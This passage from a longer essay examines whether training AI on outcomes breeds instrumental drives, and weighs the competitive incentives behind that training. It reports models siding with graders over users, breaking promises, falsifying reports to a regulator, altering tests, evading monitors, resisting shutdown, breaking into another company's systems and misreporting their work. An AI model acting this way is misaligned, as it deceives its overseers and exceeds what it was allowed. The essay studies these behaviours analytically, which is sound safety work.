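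An instrumental drive could also come from a goal that training instilled. Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who suggested that an AI with no interest in its reward button would probably still want to control it, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. Such an AI would have one of Bostrom's instrumental aims without seeking reward.

A habit should appear mostly in situations like those in training and use means that worked there. But a language model that reasons from a goal can use any means it knows about, including the many described in its training text.

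### From checkable tasks to open ones

A harmless reward therefore doesn't guarantee a harmless goal. Maier and colleagues stress that training never produces a model that satisfies its objective exactly, partly because the training examples cover only some of the situations the model will meet. A model trained on proofs might learn to write valid proofs, or it might learn to get its work accepted by any available means. Both goals earn the same reward while the model is isolated and a sound checker grades its proofs. They lead to different behavior when the model gets an email account and a manager who approves its reports.

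A commenter on Turner's later essay saw signs of the second kind of goal in OpenAI's o3. The commenter thought that such models do want to solve the task in some weak sense, where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. They sometimes use tricks that training never explicitly rewarded. But the commenter guessed that o3's goal probably didn't extend much beyond certain kinds of coding work.

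There are some reasons to think that skill carries over better than this, and that training on checkable answers alone could produce superhuman performance in open-world tasks. Much of the work of running a company consists of code, accounts and schedules that a program can check. A model can learn about law and customers by imitation, and training on past business records could teach it to forecast results without rewarding it for causing them. Greater reliability at each step would also add up over a long project.

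Some judgements have no checker, such as whether a negotiator is bluffing or whether customers will want a product that doesn't exist yet. People learn to make them partly by acting and seeing what happens. Nobody has shown that practice on proofs and programs can make a model better than the best people at these judgements.

The plan also needs skills to carry over without drives carrying over too, and the two may be hard to separate. If a model learned from proofs to keep looking for a way around every obstacle, such as by trying another lemma, that persistence would make it better at running a company, where the obstacle may be a regulator. On the other hand, training on proofs doesn't reward lying to people, so the model's ways of dealing with them would still come mainly from imitation.

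Researchers could test this by training a model only on proofs, in a sealed environment with fixed resources. They could then put the trained model and a copy from before that training in charge of simulated companies. If the trained model made more money but was no more inclined to acquire access or resist replacement, the skill would have carried over without the drives. If its profits and those inclinations both increased, sealing the training environment would offer much less protection than one would expect from the reward alone.

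## How models change as they are trained on outcomes

Part of such an experiment is easy because developers routinely save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare an early checkpoint with a late one from the same run. The comparison is most informative in situations where doing what people want and scoring well require different actions.

### False beliefs about the grader

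Training seldom produces such situations. Two models might write the same good code, one because its users want it and the other because the grader, the program that scores its answers, rewards it. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, separated the two motives by giving models false beliefs about what graders reward (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

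They started with harmless questions of style. A Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, and neither is better in general. The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts from a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model to predict these documents, so that it absorbs the claims as background knowledge.
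3. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies ordinary programming tasks and count the comprehensions.

If the first copy writes far more comprehensions than the second, the model follows the grader over its users. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so neither copy has any behaviour to imitate.

The documents have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences, because when the researchers described only one party's preference, models assumed that the others agreed. One model read that EU law required comprehensions and concluded that OpenAI's leaders must want them too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't work well either, because a capable model may recognize a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

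To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

### Early and late checkpoints of o3

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from the run in which OpenAI trained o3 for capability, without safety training. They made 36 versions of each checkpoint, covering three questions of style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law, in both directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly in all three pairings that included it. Preferences in the other pairings changed little or not at all, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive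 to the documents' descriptions of anyone's wishes.

The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or whether they recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, but found that neither explained the change.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other set had taught it the reverse. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

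| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The researchers compare odds instead of percentages because a rate near 0 or 100% can't move much further. For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise are about 6.7 to 1 under one belief and 0.1 to 1 under the other, a 68-fold difference. For the early checkpoint, the odds differ about twofold. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

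Beliefs about the grader gained influence during training, but the table does not show that the late checkpoint is simply more dishonest. When it believed that honesty would be rewarded, it kept its promise more reliably than the early one. Both checkpoints also often broke the promise before they learned from any documents, the late one at close to the 87% rate. The invented documents seem to have drawn attention to honesty in general. A model whose honesty depends on a belief about the grader will stop being honest if it loses that belief.

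A model can act on these beliefs without mentioning them. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the run discussed the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that unspoken reasoning about graders increased in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 during training, and that the model's reward fell when researchers suppressed the internal signals involved.

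These results count against a strong version of Turner's view that rewards only strengthen habits and seldom make a model think about reward. They don't establish that the grader's approval is the model's main goal, because the method compares the influence of only a few named parties, and something else could influence the model more than any of them. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being retrained, which would be an instrumental drive.

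The evidence of a trend comes from a single run, on mostly short and simple tasks, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that companies give models before release. The lack of safety training is partly an advantage for assessing the third premise, because such training would have made it harder to see the effects of rewarding capability.

### Whether cheating spreads

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming problems, with rewards for passing tests. Both had learned to pass by altering the tests. In conflicts over comprehensions, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the average shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version that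 had learned to cheat.

The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had learned something broader than one way to cheat. But the comparison was with the original models, not with copies rewarded on tests that couldn't be altered, so it can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of additional reward training on code.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend could make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as evidence that reward hacking could lead to sabotage of research.

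Sabotaging research goes well beyond chasing a score, but it need not come from an instrumental drive. Other researchers have seen bad behavior spread in a similar way after training models to imitate examples of insecure code, without any rewards. In both cases, the model may be picking up a character. Human writing contains many people who cheat in one part of life and lie in another, so a model that learns to act like a cheat may also adopt that character's other traits.

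Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, fits this explanation. Developers tell the model during training that normally forbidden behaviour is acceptable. The model may still cheat and earn the reward, but cheating no longer goes against its instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, this can reduce the spread of misbehaviour but does not always eliminate it. If acquiring power helped the model earn the reward, it would help just as much under the new instructions. The remedy's partial success therefore suggests that some of the damage comes from what cheating implies about the model's character.

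### Rewarding good conduct

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether good habits spread as bad ones do. They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and willingness to accept correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in fields such as medicine, law and engineering, with a list of what a good answer should do. In one, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a tour. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet and includes a plan to reverse any update it does make.

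The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same computing power. One received only OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with the new conversations and rewarded good conduct. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in training, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

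When the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The gain depended on the choice of reward, not just on exposure to difficult situations. When the researchers kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits had improved seven.

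Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*, published in December 2026. They report that the main findings held for GPT-OSS-20B but were much weaker for two other models. They suspect that their training conversations weren't good enough to improve newer models, which also had less room for improvement.

This is evidence against a strong version of the third premise, that large amounts of reinforcement learning inevitably ruin a model's conduct. It is not evidence that training on outcomes is harmless. The added rewards were for conduct a supervisor would approve of, which makes them closer to process supervision, and the score of 0.40 means a lot of cheating remained.

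Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that has become good at guessing what graders want will do well on tests of good behaviour for that reason alone. The wide improvement that Jagadeesh and colleagues found could therefore mean that the model's conduct had improved, or that it had learned that graders like good conduct. Testing Jagadeesh and colleagues' two models with the method of false beliefs would help to settle this. If the improved model stayed honest after being led to believe that the grader prefers finished tasks, it would be much more likely that its conduct had improved.

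### Why similar training gives different results

Cheating is widespread among leading models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules. It gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%.

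But the effect of similar rewards seems to depend on which model developers start from. Redwood Research rewarded both of its cheating models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, for passing tests on programming problems. Højmark and colleagues report Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the larger shift they measured in that model.

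Many developers use an automatic monitor to flag attempts in which a model cheats, but penalizing those attempts can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead directed what the model learned from flagged attempts into a separate set of weights, which they deleted after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

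Developers could more easily choose such remedies if they knew which parts of training made a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for studying this, developed by researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that change how often a trait appears, so that people can test explanations instead of only arguing about them.

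A simplified calculation, which isn't Apollo's own formula, illustrates the idea. Suppose the trait is reasoning about the grader, and a model trains on three kinds of task. Within each kind, the average push that training gives the trait is p × (1 − p) × the difference in success rates. Multiplying this by that kind's share of the training gives the push from that kind.

| Kind of task | Share of training | Attempts with the trait | Difference in success | Push |
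|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 60% | 2% | 0 points | 0 |
| Programming | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0.0054 |
| Essays scored by another model | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 0.0016 |

Programming supplies 77% of the total push, although the trait is twice as common in essays, so the developers could look more closely at programming. Suppose a fifth of the programming tasks have faulty tests, and the trait raises success by 90 points on those and by 2.5 points on the others, for an average of 20. Repairing the faulty tests would reduce the total push by about two-thirds. Cutting back on essays, where the trait is most visible, would reduce it much less.

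Under this calculation, a trait can also spread without helping the model succeed. If the model thinks about the grader mainly when it reasons for a long time, and long reasoning improves its answers, then attempts with the trait will succeed more often, and training will reinforce the trait along with the long reasoning. Comparing attempts of similar length would show whether this is happening. If it is, penalizing the trait would leave its source, the long reasoning, in place.

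### Does more training make it worse?

Reward-seeking increased during the o3 run, at least in how strongly beliefs about the grader influenced behaviour. *Physics of RL* gives a theoretical reason to expect this, using a simple mathematical model in which more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can help with many kinds of task, as gathering resources can.

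Released models don't follow such a simple pattern. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on their tests of good traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, although willingness to accept correction remained a relative weakness. Yet Højmark and colleagues report that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest cheating rate that the independent evaluator METR had detected in any public model under the same test set-up. Companies change their safety training, graders and tasks along with the amount of reward training, so comparing released models can't isolate the effect of the amount.

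The length of tasks seems to matter separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. In one case, it published its results despite instructions to share them only within the company.

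### From unwanted means to lasting drives

In that case, the model was still pursuing a task that someone had given it. The same is true of a model that breaks a promise to finish a program or alters the tests it has to pass. There is strong evidence for this part of the third premise, that outcome-based training can make models pursue a task, or the score for it, by means that their developers and users don't want.

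This behaviour can include seeking access to other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. They sought access because it looked useful for the task, which is an instrumental drive. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) similarly found that unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist being shut down, much as Omohundro's chess robot would. Neither case compares a model before and after outcome-based training, so we can't tell from them how much of the behaviour came from rewards and how much from human writing.

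None of these studies shows a model seeking resources or influence that would outlast its task. This matters because a drive that ends with the task gives a model no reason to accumulate anything. An agent that takes extra passwords to finish a report and then forgets them is a security problem, but its behavior would be much closer to what the classical theory predicted if it kept them in case they helped with a later task.

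Researchers could test for the second kind directly by giving an early and a late checkpoint a long series of unrelated jobs in a simulated company. The jobs would offer chances to keep access, money or favours that are useless for the current job but valuable for later ones. Some versions of the test would tell the model that its work ends today. If the late checkpoint accumulated more than the early one even in those versions, its drive would have become independent of the task. If it accumulated more only when it expected further jobs, it would be planning over a longer horizon. If the two checkpoints behaved alike, outcome-based training would have made the model more willing to cut corners without giving it goals beyond the job.

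## Competitive pressure toward outcome-trained agents

A developer worried by these results could use other methods, such as imitation and rewards for approved steps. But even if those methods can produce superhuman AI, a rival that trains on outcomes might build it sooner or sell a better product. The argument then depends on the stronger form of the fourth premise, that developers won't give up a little performance or money to get weaker instrumental drives.

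### Tools and agents

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the best option itself.

The writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tool AIs, partly because people want results more than advice. Keeping a person in the loop also limits speed. Suppose a trading system takes two seconds per decision, one for the program to decide and one for a person to approve. Making the program 100 times faster makes the whole system only about twice as fast, but removing the person as well makes it 200 times as fast.

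The person may not make the system safer. In advanced chess, where a human and a program play as a team, the humans chose most of the moves at first. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. Suppose a new alloy cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample cracked. A system that chooses its own tests can start at 500 degrees and halve the range each time, so it finds the threshold to within a degree in ten tests, whereas a system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand. The advantage can be even larger when success is rare. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip to learn from, but a robot that keeps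 trying variations on its best attempt can work towards one.

Many of the choices on Gwern's list, however, take place inside a computation, such as which training examples to use, how large an update to make and which parts of an input to concentrate on. In an online discussion of the essay, a reader who had worked in high-frequency trading objected that picking training examples is far from full autonomy. Every transformer already concentrates on some parts of its input more than others, and it learns this from ordinary next-word training. The argument therefore shows that systems with choices tend to beat systems without them, but not that developers have to reward a system for its effects on the world. Choosing real experiments is the harder case, because although people can carry out the experiments a predictor suggests, they slow it down.

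*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend that its owner use it as an agent, since it is one of the owner's most capable resources. The recommendation could be honest, but following it would still give the owner an agent.

### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler disagreed with this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected superhuman AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text, designing a circuit or criticizing a plan. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the technology could improve quickly without any single system improving itself. A general agent would need the same abilities in one system that is harder to inspect. Drexler did not object to using reinforcement learning to build the services.

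He also thought competition would push people to hand over fewer decisions than Gwern expected. In missile defence and financial trading, decisions must be made within seconds, and people will let machines make them. But a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a board deciding whether to enter a new market has time to read them. A strategy people have approved can still include very fast responses. For example, US nuclear strategy took decades to plan but provides for an immediate counterstrike.

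Drexler expected efficiency to keep services focused, because work outside the task wastes resources and developers would select against it. This argument holds for an AI service that designs circuits and gathers passwords it can't use. It doesn't hold if the passwords help with the task, because gathering them is then part of doing the task well. Drexler conceded that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents, and that somebody will probably build general agents unless others prevent it.

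So far, the market has mostly developed as Gwern predicted. Companies sell a few general models that write code, search the web and operate office software, and these models act as well as advise. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, says this is because users want agents and building them makes business sense. Drexler was more accurate about strategy, since executives still decide what their companies will do and give agents jobs within those plans. But as the jobs get longer, they include more decisions that an employee would once have taken to a manager.

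### Three routes to a power-seeking agent

The 2026 essay that traced power-seeking to credit assignment describes three ways competition could produce strongly power-seeking AI, and each depends on its own assumptions.

The leading company might train on long tasks to speed up its own research. This assumes that such training helps research much more than safer methods would, and that the company accepts the risk. Agents are clearly useful for this work. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on long tasks. A lot of AI research is programming that developers can divide into short, checkable pieces, much as Drexler proposed.

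If the leader holds back, a rival that trains on long tasks might overtake it, but only if the rival's speedup is large compared with the leader's head start. If the leader is six months ahead and the rival's research becomes 50% faster, the rival catches up in a year. If it becomes only 10% faster, catching up takes five years. The leader could use that time to learn how to train on outcomes without producing instrumental drives.

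Even if the leader holds back, a third party could also build the agent if the government, advised by the leader's models, sets restrictions that are too weak. The essay attributes this failure to poor advice, because a model never trained for long-term results may be bad at planning for them. But governments also ignore good advice, so the failure could just as easily be political. The third party would need enough chips to train a leading model, and a purchase of that size is hard to hide.

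The essay doesn't treat any of these outcomes as inevitable. It suggests that the leader give up part of its head start to build less power-seeking models, use laws to gain more time, and have the safer models help with research on controlling the riskier ones.

### Two developers and two methods

Competition can lead two companies to adopt a method that neither prefers. Suppose companies A and B share a market worth $10 billion a year in profit. Each can use a safer method or train on outcomes, and training on outcomes makes its product 5% better. Each percentage point of advantage moves $0.4 billion of profit from one company to the other, so a company gains $2 billion a year if it is the only one training on outcomes. Training on outcomes also costs a company an average of $1 billion a year in accidents and lawsuits.

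| | B uses the safer method | B trains on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the safer method** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 3, B earns 6 |
| **A trains on outcomes** | A earns 6, B earns 3 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B uses the safer method, A earns $6 billion by training on outcomes and $5 billion by using the safer method too. If B trains on outcomes, A earns $4 billion by doing the same and $3 billion by using the safer method. A therefore earns more by training on outcomes whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both train on outcomes, each earns $4 billion, $1 billion less than if both had used the safer method.

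In this example, a company trains on outcomes whenever

performance gap × profit moved per point > its own expected cost of accidents

If each point moves $0.4 billion, any gap above 2.5 points outweighs the $1 billion cost. If customers switched more readily and each point moved $2 billion, any gap above half a point would be enough. The size of the gap on long tasks is unknown, though methods such as MONA that reward only approved steps usually get less measured reward.

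Liability can change the result. Suppose training on outcomes adds a 5% chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, of which the company bears only $1 billion. If the law made the company pay for all the damage, its expected cost would exceed the $2 billion it gains from training on outcomes, so it would choose the safer method. But a company with only $30 billion to lose would expect to pay $1.5 billion and would still train on outcomes, unless the law also required insurance. Liability also can't deter companies from risking an accident so large that nobody would be left to sue them.

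Customers could have the same effect. If they noticed that the outcome-trained product sometimes lied about its work, they might value its advantage at two points instead of five. Training on outcomes would then bring in $0.8 billion and cost $1 billion. Customers can only discourage faults they notice, however. Training on outcomes also makes models more likely to finish a job, so demand for reliability may encourage it in some products and discourage it in others.

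An agreement not to train on outcomes would benefit both companies, because each earns more when neither does it than when both do. A company that secretly broke the agreement would earn an extra $1 billion a year. A $4 billion fine would offset that gain on average if inspectors caught at least a quarter of violations each year. The fine would not deter a company that could gain a permanent lead by breaking the agreement, because that lead would be worth far more than a year's profit. The agreement could also fail if a third company refused to join.

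### What developers chose in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. A company considering that much spending must expect outcome-based training to produce a considerably stronger model. Some of the environments, though, may reward only short, closed tasks.

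A year later, on September 28, 2026, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

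Someone who accepts the third premise would expect this combination from more training on long tasks. But it doesn't test that premise, because OpenAI hasn't published how GPT-6.1 Astra's training differed from the previous model's. It is better evidence about the fourth premise. A leading company in a close race held back a model that would have beaten its own best product, so competition doesn't always determine what a company releases.

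OpenAI probably lost fairly little by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, though. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers also had reasons to avoid an agent that misreports its work, and the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving. OpenAI cancelled the model but did not give up the method. Zeff reported that the company would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

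Customers have less influence over models that a company uses only for its own research. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. But buyers cannot reject an internal model, and a company can use one to speed up its research without releasing anything.

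### Calls for a slower pace

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the risks of powerful AI. According to Quartz's summary, he argued that the prize is so large that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. In September, he still called for a global slowdown. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed.

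These statements fit the two-developer example, in which both companies would prefer that neither trained on outcomes, but each does so when deciding alone. Agreeing in public is easy, so a better test is whether the companies accept enforceable limits. At the time, The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) said it was unclear how far they would go. When Anthropic published figures on its use of AI in research, it said it would expect those figures to shift if companies coordinated on pace, which suggests that it did not plan to slow down as much alone.

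A slowdown could even increase the share of outcome-based training. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan thought one drawback of OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss was that they could shift development towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. An agreement meant to reduce instrumental drives would have to limit the share of training that uses rewards, the length of the tasks, and what a model can gain by acting on the world.

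Inspectors would then need to see how each company trains its models, the information companies try hardest to keep from one another. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR unusually wide access to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Under an agreement, inspectors could similarly see the details and tell rivals only whether a company had kept to the limits, provided the rivals trusted the inspectors.

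### Money for other methods

Developers of general AI that doesn't act have far less money than developers of agents. LawZero, which is building the Scientist AI predictor, started in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than thirty times as much on reinforcement learning environments alone. LawZero has no working product yet, so customers can't compare its approach with the leading agents.

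The difference in funding reflects what investors expect to sell, and it also helps make those expectations come true. If one method gets thirty times the money, it will probably improve faster, and the performance gap will grow even if the two methods started out equally promising. A government or a group of donors could narrow the gap by funding a serious attempt at the alternative. In the two-developer example, narrowing the gap works as well as raising the cost of accidents.

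Customers who want predictions already pay for systems that only predict. Google develops weather models that don't need to act, and drug companies use predicted protein structures because their own chemists decide what to do next. The pressure to build agents is strongest where customers want a whole job done for them.

### A fact about incentives

If safer methods can produce superhuman agents that are only slightly weaker or more expensive, the link between intelligence and instrumental drives would be a matter of incentives, like the link between factories and smoke. Steel can be made without polluting the surrounding air, but factories polluted it for as long as clean production cost more and their owners didn't pay for the damage. Laws and better equipment changed that. Liability, insurance, inspections and research funding could similarly change the kind of AI that companies build,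 without any discovery about the nature of minds.

If the safer methods can't produce such agents, changing the incentives to choose one method over another won't help. The link would then come from the available technology, and incentives would determine only whether anyone built them. If MIRI is right that skill at long projects is essentially the same as pursuing goals, the link would come from the nature of minds, and competition would affect only how soon people encountered it.
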